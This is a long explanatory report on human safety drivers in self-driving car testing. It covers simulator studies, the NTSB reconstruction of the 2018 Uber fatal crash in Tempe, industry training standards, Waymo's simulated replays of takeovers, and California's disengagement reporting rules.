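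Part of the delay seems to come from supervising instead of driving. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator experiment, drivers supervising with their hands off the wheel made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than when they drove themselves. When driving manually, most people began to respond before they had to. A driver eases off near a parked van without much thought, but a supervisor first has to decide that the car should have eased off.

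Noticing the error does not always resolve it. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers overtake slower traffic on a simulated two-lane road. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if the software had not detected the rider. The researchers warned the drivers in advance that the automation could cause collisions. With one of the two steering systems, the driver and the automation pushed on the wheel at the same time. With the other, the automation yielded to a light force from the driver and began to take back the steering once that force had been absent for more than a second.

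Drivers felt less in control when the wheel resisted them or the car seemed to have different intentions. The 24 drivers were young adults from one university, and the researchers treat their findings as preliminary. But the second steering system poses a danger regardless of drivers' opinions. If the driver corrects the car and then relaxes briefly, the software still has not detected the motorcyclist and can steer the car back towards him. A test car should therefore stay out of self-driving mode after a takeover until the safety driver deliberately switches it back on.

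### Displays, sounds and collision alarms

One way to help safety drivers is to make subtle failures obvious by showing or announcing what the software has missed. Wang and colleagues tested this with graphics overlaid on the driver's view of the road ahead. One group saw a coloured box around every object the car had detected, a second saw a green line marking the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. When the car failed, the hazard had no box around it, or the green line ran straight through it.

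The boxes improved drivers' ratings of their own awareness of the situation. The green line did not, but it raised their trust in the car by about 15 points, on a scale where the average rating was 46, and the boxes and line together raised it by about 21. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether people took over, but with only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A further analysis suggested that the boxes might have helped indirectly, by improving awareness.

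The rise in trust is worrying because these cars were failing every few minutes, and in Volvo's experiments the drivers who trusted the car most were the ones who crashed. For a test car, the boxes look more useful than the line. If a stationary queue has no box around it, the safety driver can suspect a failure from 100 metres away, well before the car reaches its normal braking point. The car's movement can't reveal the problem that early. But the safety driver would have to notice that a box is missing from a busy picture, which is a good reason to give the job to a second person with a screen.

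An audible alert does not require the safety driver to look at anything. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, Templeton suggested that a test car could make a noise whenever its software ignores something as a sensor ghost, a false reading not caused by a real object. The idea is clever because the software already has this information and the driver does not. Its value depends on how often ghosts occur, since a driver would look up at a noise once an hour but would soon stop noticing one every ten seconds. The noise also would not help with an object that the sensors never registered.

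Templeton also proposed an independent collision detector with its own alarm. He noted that it may produce too many false alarms, because it will be worse than the self-driving system; otherwise the developer would use it to drive the car. But a detector that is worse overall can still be useful if it tends to miss different things from the self-driving system. It could also sound only after the car has passed its normal braking point without slowing. In the example of the queue, an alarm that sounded between 53 and 38 metres away would leave a driver who responds in 0.84 seconds enough room to stop, and would not go off every time the car approached a queue correctly. It would still fail when pedestrians step out at close range.

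His other objection is that alarms breed complacency, since a safety driver may look away, trusting the car to beep if anyone is in front of it. How much this matters depends on how good the alarm is. If a safety driver working alone misses one subtle failure in 100, an alarm that catches 90% of them would cut the miss rate to one in 1,000, assuming the driver always responds to it in time. Only the remaining 10% would depend on the driver's own watchfulness, so the driver would have to become more than ten times worse at spotting failures unaided before the alarm did more harm than good. If the alarm caught only half, the driver would have to become more than twice as bad. False alarms make both cases worse, because a driver who has heard 20 of them may not brake when the next alarm is real.

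The complacency objection is therefore much stronger against a poor alarm than against a good one. In a simulator experiment with 91 participants, de Winter and colleagues at Delft looked for a way to reduce both distrust and overreliance. Some participants drove the car themselves, with a computer that took control only if an eye-tracker showed that they were distracted. The researchers wanted to minimize the false alarms that drivers notice and to avoid announcing whether the backup was active, since people are less likely to rely on help they do not know they have. A developer could try the same with a collision detector by having it brake the car instead of sounding a bell, but safety drivers would find out the first time it braked.

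## Keeping safety drivers attentive

Safety drivers can intervene when in doubt only if they are watching the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's safety driver had been looking down at the centre console until about a second before impact.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), using the software's log, a video of the safety driver and data from her phone account.

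### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a test route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. The woman was crossing from the left, at a place with street lighting but no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
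| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
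| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency but holds off braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The software had detected her early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It predicted each object's path partly from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As a result, it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving along the next lane.

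Uber had also restricted emergency braking to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking (more than 7 m/s², or braking that began very abruptly), the software waited for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and gave the safety driver a chance to take over. But the car gave the safety driver no signal that this second had begun. If the collision was unavoidable by the end of the second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

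The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help, since Google's drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond to one. Even if the alert had come at the start of the one-second wait, 1.2 seconds before impact, a driver with that response time would have had about a third of a second to brake, enough to slow the car by perhaps 7 mph.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had the car switch them off in self-driving mode because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, about 50 metres away. A driver who responded in 0.84 seconds and braked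 as hard as the road allowed would have stopped in about 38 metres. The warning alone might have prevented the crash, although someone looking at a phone would probably have responded more slowly.

### What a watching driver could have done

A television show was streaming on the safety driver's account throughout the trip. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console and spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it.

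A driver who was watching the road would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a long bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the crash site, as the woman entered the lane next to the car's. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds. That estimate looks conservative, because it appears to assume that a braking car covers as much ground per second as one at full speed. At the speed and grip that investigators measured, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, so the driver had about 2.7 seconds to start braking. Even someone who took 2.5 seconds to react to an unexpected failure would have stopped three or four metres short of the crash site.

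Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, not because the software had misclassified something. Under Google's rule of taking over at any doubt, a watching driver would probably have acted sooner, since a person walking towards the car's lane while the car holds its speed is a good reason for doubt. But neither rule helps if the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't see the person.

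### One driver and few checks

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The second sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, gave both jobs to the driver, and used the change to put more cars on the road. The Tempe driver had begun training in the passenger seat and switched to training for the solo job that October, five months before the crash.

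The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a safeguard by taking the second person out of its test cars, because that person could have spotted the hazard and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. The reminder may have mattered more here, since few people would watch television beside a colleague who might report them. Drivers working alone also sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, so glancing down at the console became part of the job.

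Uber had a camera pointing at the driver, but its managers seldom checked the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Finding that many through occasional checks should have suggested that others had not been caught. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe driver's recordings before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

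The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

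The NTSB described long distraction of this kind as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. The show was already streaming when the car reached the public road, so if complacency is the explanation, the driver had probably developed it on earlier trips, including the 73 times she had completed this route in self-driving mode.

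Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### Choosing and training safety drivers

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme linked to SAE, published its *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) in the same month that the NTSB adopted its report. The voluntary guide covers the testing of Level 4 and Level 5 cars on public roads.

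Keeping safety drivers attentive begins with recruitment. A candidate needs at least three years' driving experience and no serious moving violations in the previous three years, and must pass a driving assessment, a drug test and a background check. The company should also use interviews and questionnaires to look for a safety mindset. The consortium wants people who are interested in new technology but "not naively confident" in it, and who expect it to fail.

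This is sensible because all the crashes in Volvo's test-track experiments involved drivers who reported high trust in the automation. But an interview can only measure what candidates think before they have seen the car drive well for months. It is harder to keep drivers expecting the car to fail after that, and most of the consortium's training seems designed to do this.

Trainees start in a classroom and then drive by hand on a closed course, where they practise stopping, evasive manoeuvres and noticing when their attention has slipped. They must pass a written exam and a driving test before moving on to the self-driving system. They then learn what each sensor does well and badly, so they can adjust how much they trust the car as conditions change.

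Trainees next supervise the car on the closed course. At first, people act out scripted movements and the trainers know how the car will respond. In the fault-injection training that follows, trainers deliberately cause a failure, or present a situation the software can't handle, so that the trainee has to take over. For example, they might stop the software from detecting a dummy pedestrian and let the car drive towards it. Trainees also supervise the car while part of its system is not working properly, to learn how it behaves. The consortium says that companies should never do fault-injection evaluations on public roads, and it suggests using simulators for scenarios that could injure someone.

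Fault injection lets a trainee experience a subtle failure without waiting months for one on the road. This probably helps, but the drivers in Wang and colleagues' simulator experiment had all practised on a silent failure beforehand and still failed to take over in about 15% of the events. Safety drivers also know that nobody will inject a fault on a public road, and on an ordinary working day they see again that the car usually works. The consortium recommends periodic refresher courses that include fault injection, partly because drivers get few chances to practise these skills during road testing.

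Trainees finish with supervised driving on public roads, sometimes starting in the second seat. After that, the company should brief the crew at least daily on software changes and known limitations. A useful briefing for Uber's car would have mentioned that the software did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's training did cover jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but a driver who knows that the software cannot predict their paths has much more reason to watch for them.

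### Crews, breaks, phones and cameras

On paper, Uber already had versions of several of the consortium's rules:

| | Consortium's practice, 2019 | Uber in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | At least three years | One to three years, depending on age |
| Training | Classroom, closed course, fault injection, supervised road driving | At least three weeks of classroom, closed course and road driving with a mentor |
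| Crew | Two people recommended in early-stage testing | One |
| Breaks | 15 minutes every two hours, as a baseline | 20 to 40 minutes after at most four and a half hours |
| Personal devices | Banned for the driver; banned for the second person while the car drives itself | Banned for the driver |
| Monitoring | Real-time warnings, or periodic review of recordings | Recordings that managers seldom reviewed |

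The breaks would have made no difference in Tempe, where the safety driver had been at the controls for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Breaks address tiredness, which is a danger on long shifts, but people can lose interest in a car that drives well much sooner than they get tired. The consortium found no definitive research on how long a safety driver's shift should be. It pointed companies to the limits for other jobs, which range from eight hours for some pilots to twelve for railway workers, and left them to choose. After the crash, Uber set a stricter limit of four hours a shift in the driver's seat.

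A second person does more to counter inattention, but the consortium recommends one only for early-stage testing. It defines that stage as demonstrating a prototype in its real operating environment. Under this definition, the stage could include nearly all supervised testing, or it could end whenever a company decides that its software has matured. The consortium also warns that staying vigilant gets harder as the software improves, so a company could follow its advice and remove the second person just when the driver most needs one.

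The consortium asks for a driver-monitoring system that records the driver. Depending on the system under test, the monitor should also sound warnings based on alertness, eye direction, head position and whether the hands are near the wheel. Uber's post-crash equipment worked roughly this way. When the driver looked away for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.

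Such a system could probably have prevented the Tempe crash if Uber had set it strictly enough. A chime three seconds into the driver's last glance down would have come about three seconds before impact, when the car was nearly 60 metres from the pedestrian and could have stopped in about 40. A chime after five seconds would have sounded at about the moment the driver looked up anyway. The three-second setting would also have gone off about seven times in the last three minutes of the trip, and the reports would probably have exposed her phone use long before that night.

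The system would have missed the other 16 glances in those three minutes because they lasted less than three seconds. Eye tracking also can't detect drivers who watch the road but trust the car to deal with whatever is on it. In Volvo's experiments, 28% of drivers hit an object they were looking at, and a camera would not have detected a problem. Monitoring is therefore much better at preventing distractions like television than at making drivers suspicious of the software.

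The consortium also accepts a system without live warnings if the company periodically reviews the recordings, but it does not say how often. This arrangement is uncomfortably similar to what Uber claimed to be doing before the crash.

### What SAE J3018 adds

SAE first published J3018, its guidance on testing prototypes on public roads, in 2015, so the industry had written advice on training and overseeing safety drivers three years before the Tempe crash. The December 2020 revision added material from the consortium's practice and raised the document from an information report to a recommended practice. J3018 also covers Level 3 prototypes, which the consortium left out.

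J3018 also covers the vehicle and the people who manage the tests. SAE International advises developers to check that the hardware and software they add do not interfere with the original car's systems. It also recommends that novice testers work alongside experienced ones, and that engineers tune the software during a test only after someone qualified has judged the risk acceptable. The advice on interference might have helped in Tempe, where Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking because of a radar conflict. After the crash, Uber changed its own radars' frequency and kept both systems running.

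J3018 also covers workload, the choice of routes, checks before each trip and debriefing afterwards. According to *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, a trade-press summary, SAE recommends two people in the car, partly so that they keep each other attentive.

In his blog post *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), Koopman called the standard an excellent starting point but "a bit light" on measuring whether safety drivers reduce the risk. It seemed to him to assume that training would make road testing acceptably safe, and he wanted companies to monitor their drivers' performance too. J3018 explicitly excludes collecting data on safety drivers' performance from its scope, so a company can follow the standard without learning how many failures its drivers miss.

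Koopman also recommended that the takeover controls meet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, since an attentive driver is little help if the car doesn't respond to the brake pedal.

The 2020 edition of J3018 is still the latest. In July 2026 SAE International added a certification for individual drivers, described in *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026). Drivers take a skills examination with an approved examiner, and companies can use the certificate when hiring. This should make candidates easier to compare, but people tend to be attentive during an examination, so the certificate is weaker evidence of how attentive a driver will be in the third hour of a quiet shift.

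Companies do not have to follow J3018 unless a regulator requires it. In 2024 Koopman was still urging every company testing on public roads to conform to it, and suggesting that transport departments endorse it instead of writing their own training requirements, as some states had already done. In 2018, influenced by the Tempe crash, Pennsylvania issued guidance that called for a second person in the front seat above 25 mph, or enhanced training for a driver working alone. The permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had obtained one by late 2019, and all used two people. Arizona, where the crash happened, had added no requirements for testing with a safety driver by then.

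### No threshold and no acceptable miss rate

The consortium expects safety drivers to anticipate failures and to control the car when one occurs. It does not say how likely a failure must seem before the driver takes over, either as a number or in words such as "any doubt", so Google's instruction and Uber's much higher threshold could both fit its guidance.

It also sets no limit on how many failures a safety driver may miss, which seems the more serious omission. Trainees must pass their tests, but the consortium gives no pass mark for fault injection, and a company would find it hard to set one. A driver who misses one fault in ten still has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row. Trainers would need about 300 faults without a miss to be reasonably confident that a driver misses fewer than one in 100. Even that result would probably overstate the driver's reliability, because trainees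 on a closed course know that faults are coming.

### Tesla's safety monitors

The consortium uses SAE's definition of an in-vehicle fallback test driver, someone who can respond to unexpected behaviour by braking, accelerating, steering and changing gear from inside the car. Tesla's first safety monitors in Austin, who started in June 2025, do not seem to have met that definition. They sat in the passenger seat with a stop control within easy reach and, at best, could lean across to grab the wheel. Even a perfectly attentive monitor in that seat would have had fewer ways to avoid a collision than Uber's driver.

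A Tesla employee behind the wheel has the full set of controls but can still stop paying attention. In November 2025 Ars Technica reported that a driver in one of Tesla's cars in San Francisco had been filmed asleep. One video cannot show how often this happens. A monitoring system can detect a sleeping driver much more easily than a two-second glance at a phone, and an alert colleague in the next seat would have noticed at once. Paying passengers are a poor substitute for that colleague because nobody has trained them or asked them to watch the driver.

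In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that the company had begun giving rides in Austin with no monitor in the car. This removes the risk that a monitor will fall asleep, along with the protection an alert monitor provides.

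## Checking by simulation whether a takeover was needed

The safety driver who steered round the parked van never found out what the software would have done. Engineers can estimate this afterwards by simulating how the car would have driven on from the moment of the takeover. This helps them separate needless takeovers from the few that prevented a crash, and estimate how often the car would have hit something without a safety driver.

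### Replaying a takeover step by step

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo does this. The test car logs its position, heading, speed, acceleration and sensor data. Engineers load the moments before the takeover into a simulator, where the self-driving software continues driving for a few seconds. In the van example, the simulated car might move left and pass with 40 centimetres to spare.

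For its published figures, Waymo ran the same software version that the car had used on the road. A newer version would probably have done better, but only because engineers had learned from those takeovers.

Engineers next check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with another road user. At first they assume that everyone else moved exactly as in the recording, which can produce false collisions. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a test car that starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and keeps going, so the car behind has no reason to slow. In the simulation the test car slows and the car behind hits it, though a real driver would probably have braked.

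When paths overlap like this, engineers replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have responded. The simulated person notices something unexpected, such as the car ahead braking, and after a delay brakes or swerves as hard as a person realistically could. Waymo calibrated these models on data from real crashes and near-crashes, and uses separate models for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

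If the paths still overlap, the event is a simulated contact. Engineers then estimate how badly it would have injured someone, based on what collided, at what speed and at what angle.

They can also vary the speeds, timings and angles, because a single replay may not show how narrowly the car avoided a collision. If the simulated car clears the van in the original version but scrapes it in 300 of 1,000 variations, it would be wrong to call the takeover needless. Waymo's 2016 report does not explain how many bad variations make a takeover necessary.

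### Google's 13 simulated contacts

Google's 2015 report to the California DMV covers September 2014 to November 2015, when its cars drove 424,331 miles in self-driving mode on the state's public roads.

| Event | Number | Average miles between events |
|---|---|---|
| All reportable disengagements | 341 | 1,244 |
| Faults that the software announced | 272 | 1,560 |
| Takeovers needed for safety | 69 | 6,150 |
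| Simulated contacts, out of those 69 | 13 | 32,600 |

In three of the 13 simulated contacts, another driver's move led to the contact. In two, the test car would have hit a traffic cone. The Associated Press article *Questions and answers about new self-driving car safety data* (Pritchard, 2016) put the number of would-be accidents at 11, which matches the total without the cones. Leaving out the cones is reasonable for counting harm to people, although software that drives into a cone may also drive into something more important.

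In Google's simulation, the car would have avoided contact in 56 of the 69 cases, about four in five. This doesn't show that the safety drivers were wrong to act, since some of the 56 may have been close calls. The 13 simulated contacts are very few compared with the many thousands of routine switches that Google left out, as expected when drivers are told to take over if they have any doubt.

The count of 13 contacts is probably more reliable than the count of 69 takeovers that safety "required", because deciding what safety required involves judgement. Waymo's 2016 report says that replays help to determine which events have safety significance. But if Google replayed every takeover, it would have found the contacts regardless of how it first classified each event.

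Thirteen contacts is still a small number, and if contacts happen at random, a true rate anywhere between one in 19,000 miles and one in 61,000 could easily have produced 13 in that distance. That range accounts for chance but not for mistakes in the simulation, and both affect any estimate of the car's risk based on one contact per 32,600 miles.

### Waymo's count for 2019

Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. They added 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel up to September 2020. They combined actual and simulated contacts to estimate how many there would have been if no safety driver had ever stepped in. They counted every contact, including one in which a pedestrian walked into a stationary car.

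| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of minor injury, no airbag deployment | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of minor injury, with airbag deployment in either vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 were real collisions that followed a takeover and would have been worse without it, so the paper counts them by their simulated outcome. By this estimate, the safety drivers prevented 27 of 47 contacts and made two others less severe.

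How much safety drivers could do to prevent a collision depended on where the danger came from. They can brake for a car that pulls out of a driveway, but can do little about an inattentive driver behind them. Of the 16 rear-end collisions, 14 actually happened, and in all 14 another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Of the 15 angled collisions, in which one vehicle crossed or turned into another's path, 14 occurred only in simulation, as did nine of the ten sideswipes.

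Waymo emphasises that other road users broke a rule or made an error in nearly all the contacts, including the eight with airbag deployment. This is convincing for the lorry that failed to stop at a stop sign, but less so for four simulated contacts in which the test car slowed for a right turn with its indicator on and another driver tried to pass on its right. Whoever was legally at fault, the repetition suggests that the way the car approached these turns may have encouraged the other drivers' mistakes.

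The 29 simulated contacts amount to about one per 210,000 miles, more than six times the distance per contact in Google's 2015 report. Better software surely explains some of the increase, but it is hard to say how much, because the cars were driving in another state and Waymo's models of other people's reactions may have changed too.

Fewer than 0.1% of disengagements led to simulated contact. If that figure applies to the same miles, the cars must have left self-driving mode at least 29,000 times, or at least about once every 210 miles. Many of these disengagements were routine and had nothing to do with doubt, so the contact rate is not directly comparable to the 0.1% threshold worked out earlier for a safety driver who weighs both mistakes correctly.

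The absence of severe contacts is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Schwall and colleagues acknowledge, 6.1 million miles is far too few to measure the rate of severe crashes.

### How other people would have reacted

A small change in a simulated driver's response time can decide whether a replay ends in a crash. Suppose the test car is travelling at 40 mph with another car 18 metres behind, a gap of about one second. The software starts to brake hard for a plastic bag, and the safety driver takes over and keeps going. The replay leaves out the takeover, so the test car brakes to a stop at 7 m/s², and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay. An attentive driver could plausibly take either 0.8 or 1.2 seconds to respond. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, the car behind stops nearly 4 metres short, but with 1.2 seconds it hits the test car at about 16 mph.

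For these figures, Waymo used models that give one fixed response to each situation, so an event like this counts as either a contact or no contact. Schwall and colleagues suggest that assigning probabilities might be better. The difference could be large. Suppose that, without a takeover, each of 10,000 events had a one-in-1,000 chance of a collision because the other driver might have been looking at a phone. About ten of them would have ended in a crash, but a model in which everyone responds normally would count none.

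A later experiment shows that a driver model can hide risk. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated one car following another, copied the simulated world at a chosen moment and made the leading car brake in the copy. In a pilot run with the default settings of a common car-following model, the cars never collided, because the model keeps very large gaps. The researchers then varied the simulated drivers from timid to aggressive across 4,200 braking tests, and recorded the smallest gap in each test as well as any collision. Waymo could also record the smallest gaps, since a count of near misses would be less sensitive to the exact response time than a count of collisions.

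*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) reports a similar problem. Its estimates of how often a skilled and attentive driver could prevent a collision depended strongly on the choice of driver model. It suggests testing real people in a driving simulator for some of the scenarios and using models for the rest. Such simulator experiments would be a good test of Waymo's proprietary reaction models.

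Analysts also have to decide when a reaction model applies. In one of Waymo's eight most severe events, a car was coming the wrong way down the test car's lane late at night. In the replay, the test car stopped, and the oncoming car hit it at 29 mph because Waymo assumed that the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not react. This assumption counted against Waymo, because a simulated driver who reacted might have swerved, and the table would not have included the contact.

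The procedure has a bias in the other direction, because Waymo uses reaction models only when the first replay shows an overlap. Suppose the safety driver brakes sharply beside the van, and a pedestrian behind it hears the tyres and stays where he is, when he might otherwise have stepped out. He also stands still in the replay, so the simulated car passes without touching him and engineers have no reason to model his reaction.

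### Who checks the replays, and what they miss

Waymo also has a conflict of interest, since a low count helps the company and its own employees build the reaction models, run the simulator and classify the results. Several of its choices in the 2020 paper went against its interests, such as keeping the 2019 software and including touches at walking pace. But outsiders cannot rerun a replay without the logs and the software. After the 2015 report, Consumer Watchdog called on Google to publish any video it had of the incidents. Video would help outsiders judge the clear cases, but not those that depend on a few tenths of a second.

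Replays also start from takeovers, so they miss failures that the safety driver did not notice. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian and the car hits him before the safety driver reacts, Waymo's pooled total would include that actual contact, but Google's figure of 13 would not. If the pedestrian stays on the pavement, there is no takeover to replay, but the pooled total is still correct for those miles because the error would have caused no harm even without a safety driver.

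Waymo supplements replays with other tests. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), neither simulation nor actual driving is enough by itself to decide that a car is ready. Waymo (2022) describes staging hazards on its test track, such as a pedestrian who breaks away from a group outside a restaurant. Engineers record the scene, then alter speeds and positions in simulation until the car needs an urgent manoeuvre to avoid a collision. This lets them test the software on hazards that no safety driver has met.

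These tests also depend on a model of human behaviour. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) uses a simulated driver whose eyes are always on the road as its standard. Waymo can make this standard stricter or looser by changing one number in the response-time formula, much like choosing quicker or slower human drivers for the comparison.

### Disengagement rates as a league table

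Few people outside the industry looked at simulated contacts, because the number of disengagements was easier to compare. When California published the first reports in January 2016, Pritchard compared Google's 341 disengagements in 424,000 miles with the combined total for five other companies, which was more than 2,400 in about 36,000 miles, or one every 15 miles. Tesla reported no disengagements and no test miles. Pritchard warned that the numbers did not account for road conditions or how hard each company had pushed its cars.

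A year later, the headline of IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* called every disengagement reported by nine companies a problem. Waymo drove over 95% of the miles but had under 5% of the disengagements.

Waymo's disengagement rate fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles, then to 0.18 in 2017 and 0.09 in 2018, or one disengagement every 11,017 miles. In its blog post on the 2018 figures, Waymo wrote that a lower rate shows the cars are getting better, but also that disengagements in new territory are "actually a good thing" because engineers learn from them. Both statements can be true, but companies ranked by disengagement rate get credit only for a low rate.

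Companies can lower their reported disengagement rate without improving the software. They can test on easier roads, classify fewer takeovers as required for safety, or let safety drivers know that early takeovers look bad. In 2018 Waymo drove 1.2 million miles in California and reported roughly 110 disengagements. If its staff had classified another 110 of what were probably thousands of routine takeovers as reportable, the rate would have doubled. Nothing in these reports suggests that Waymo manipulated the count, but it reported so few of its takeovers that honest differences in judgement could have changed the rate substantially.

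The reports also gave California no way to tell whether a falling rate reflected better software or safety drivers who had learned to hesitate.

Companies complained about this for years. VentureBeat (2020) reported that Urmson asked whether 100 million miles in a flat, dry, empty area were comparable to 100 miles in a busy city like Pittsburgh. Aurora objected that people treated the data as a "report card".

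In February 2026, the California DMV announced the figures for the year to November 2025 in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* and stated that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

### What California requires instead

California first considered requiring broader reports. A deleted section, still shown in California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), would have made companies report almost every disengagement monthly, including any that the safety driver thought appropriate. They would have had to do so "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predicted whether a crash was likely. This would have removed most of the room for judgement about which takeovers safety required, but it would also have added thousands of routine entries.

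Companies objected to the burden, and the California DMV agreed with them in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The DMV later said the old rule covered precautionary takeovers, but that description fits this abandoned draft much better than the rule companies had been following.

The replacement covers takeovers in response to a system failure. Under the January 2026 text, companies must report these takeovers monthly, giving the date, time, precise location and a plain-language account of the cause of each. They must include a failure even if a replay showed no crash. The duty begins 120 days after the rules take effect, so the first reports were not due before the autumn of 2026.

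The new reports probably wouldn't capture all 13 of Google's simulated contacts. In three of them, another driver made the decisive move, and the software may not have malfunctioned. The company would be the first to decide whether driving at a traffic cone counts as a malfunction or as poor design. Companies also don't have to include simulated contacts on the reporting form, so they can choose whether to publish this figure, which was the most informative one in Google's report. The DMV can demand sensor data and camera footage only for failures it knows about.

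The hard-braking reports leave less to judgement, because a company can't reclassify hard braking as routine. In the version the DMV described in February, a company must report braking harder than 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. But the rule would not cover the street with the parked van if its limit were 25 mph, and a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian produces no braking to report. If a safety driver's own braking counts, companies will also have a new reason to discourage it.

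The rules may also let outsiders examine the replays more closely. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, a company must now submit a safety case, a document setting out its evidence that the car is safe, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to assess it. If a company relies on replays, those experts could ask how its simulated drivers react and how the count changes when those drivers react more slowly.

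The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full driverless service, and still lists disengagements among the measures that decide whether a company may advance. This would give companies an even stronger reason to keep disengagements low, since a cautious safety driver could delay the company's move to driverless service.

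## Calculating the combined risk of car and safety driver

Replays estimate how often a test car would crash if nobody corrected it. On the road, a safety driver supervises the car, so the risk to other road users also depends on how many of its failures the safety driver misses.

Let D be the average distance the car would travel between crashes if nobody intervened, and m the share of those would-be crashes that the safety driver fails to prevent. The car and the driver together then crash once every

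**D / m miles**

If the car alone would crash every 10,000 miles and the safety driver misses one failure in 50, the pair crashes every 500,000 miles. Koopman and Osyk use the same calculation, multiplying the car's failure rate by the share of failures that the supervisor doesn't correct. This product is only part of the total. Some crashes happen because of a takeover, and some would happen whoever was driving. If T is the rate of crashes that takeovers cause and U the rate of crashes that neither the car nor the driver could avoid, then:

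**crashes per mile = m / D + T + U**

### Ordinary crash rates

Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* lists rough crash rates for ordinary human drivers to compare with the result. The last column below shows how many failures a safety driver could miss and still match each rate, leaving out T and U for now. Here D is 32,600 miles, the distance between simulated contacts in Google's 2015 report.

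| Event | Miles per event, ordinary drivers | Largest m that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Small dent | 100,000 | 33% |
| Dent that leads to an insurance claim | 250,000 | 13% |
| Crash reported to police | 500,000 | 6.5% |
| Crash with an injury | 2 million | 1.6% |
| Death | 80 million | Not comparable |
| Death on a highway | 180 million | Not comparable |
| Death of a pedestrian | 600 million | Not comparable |

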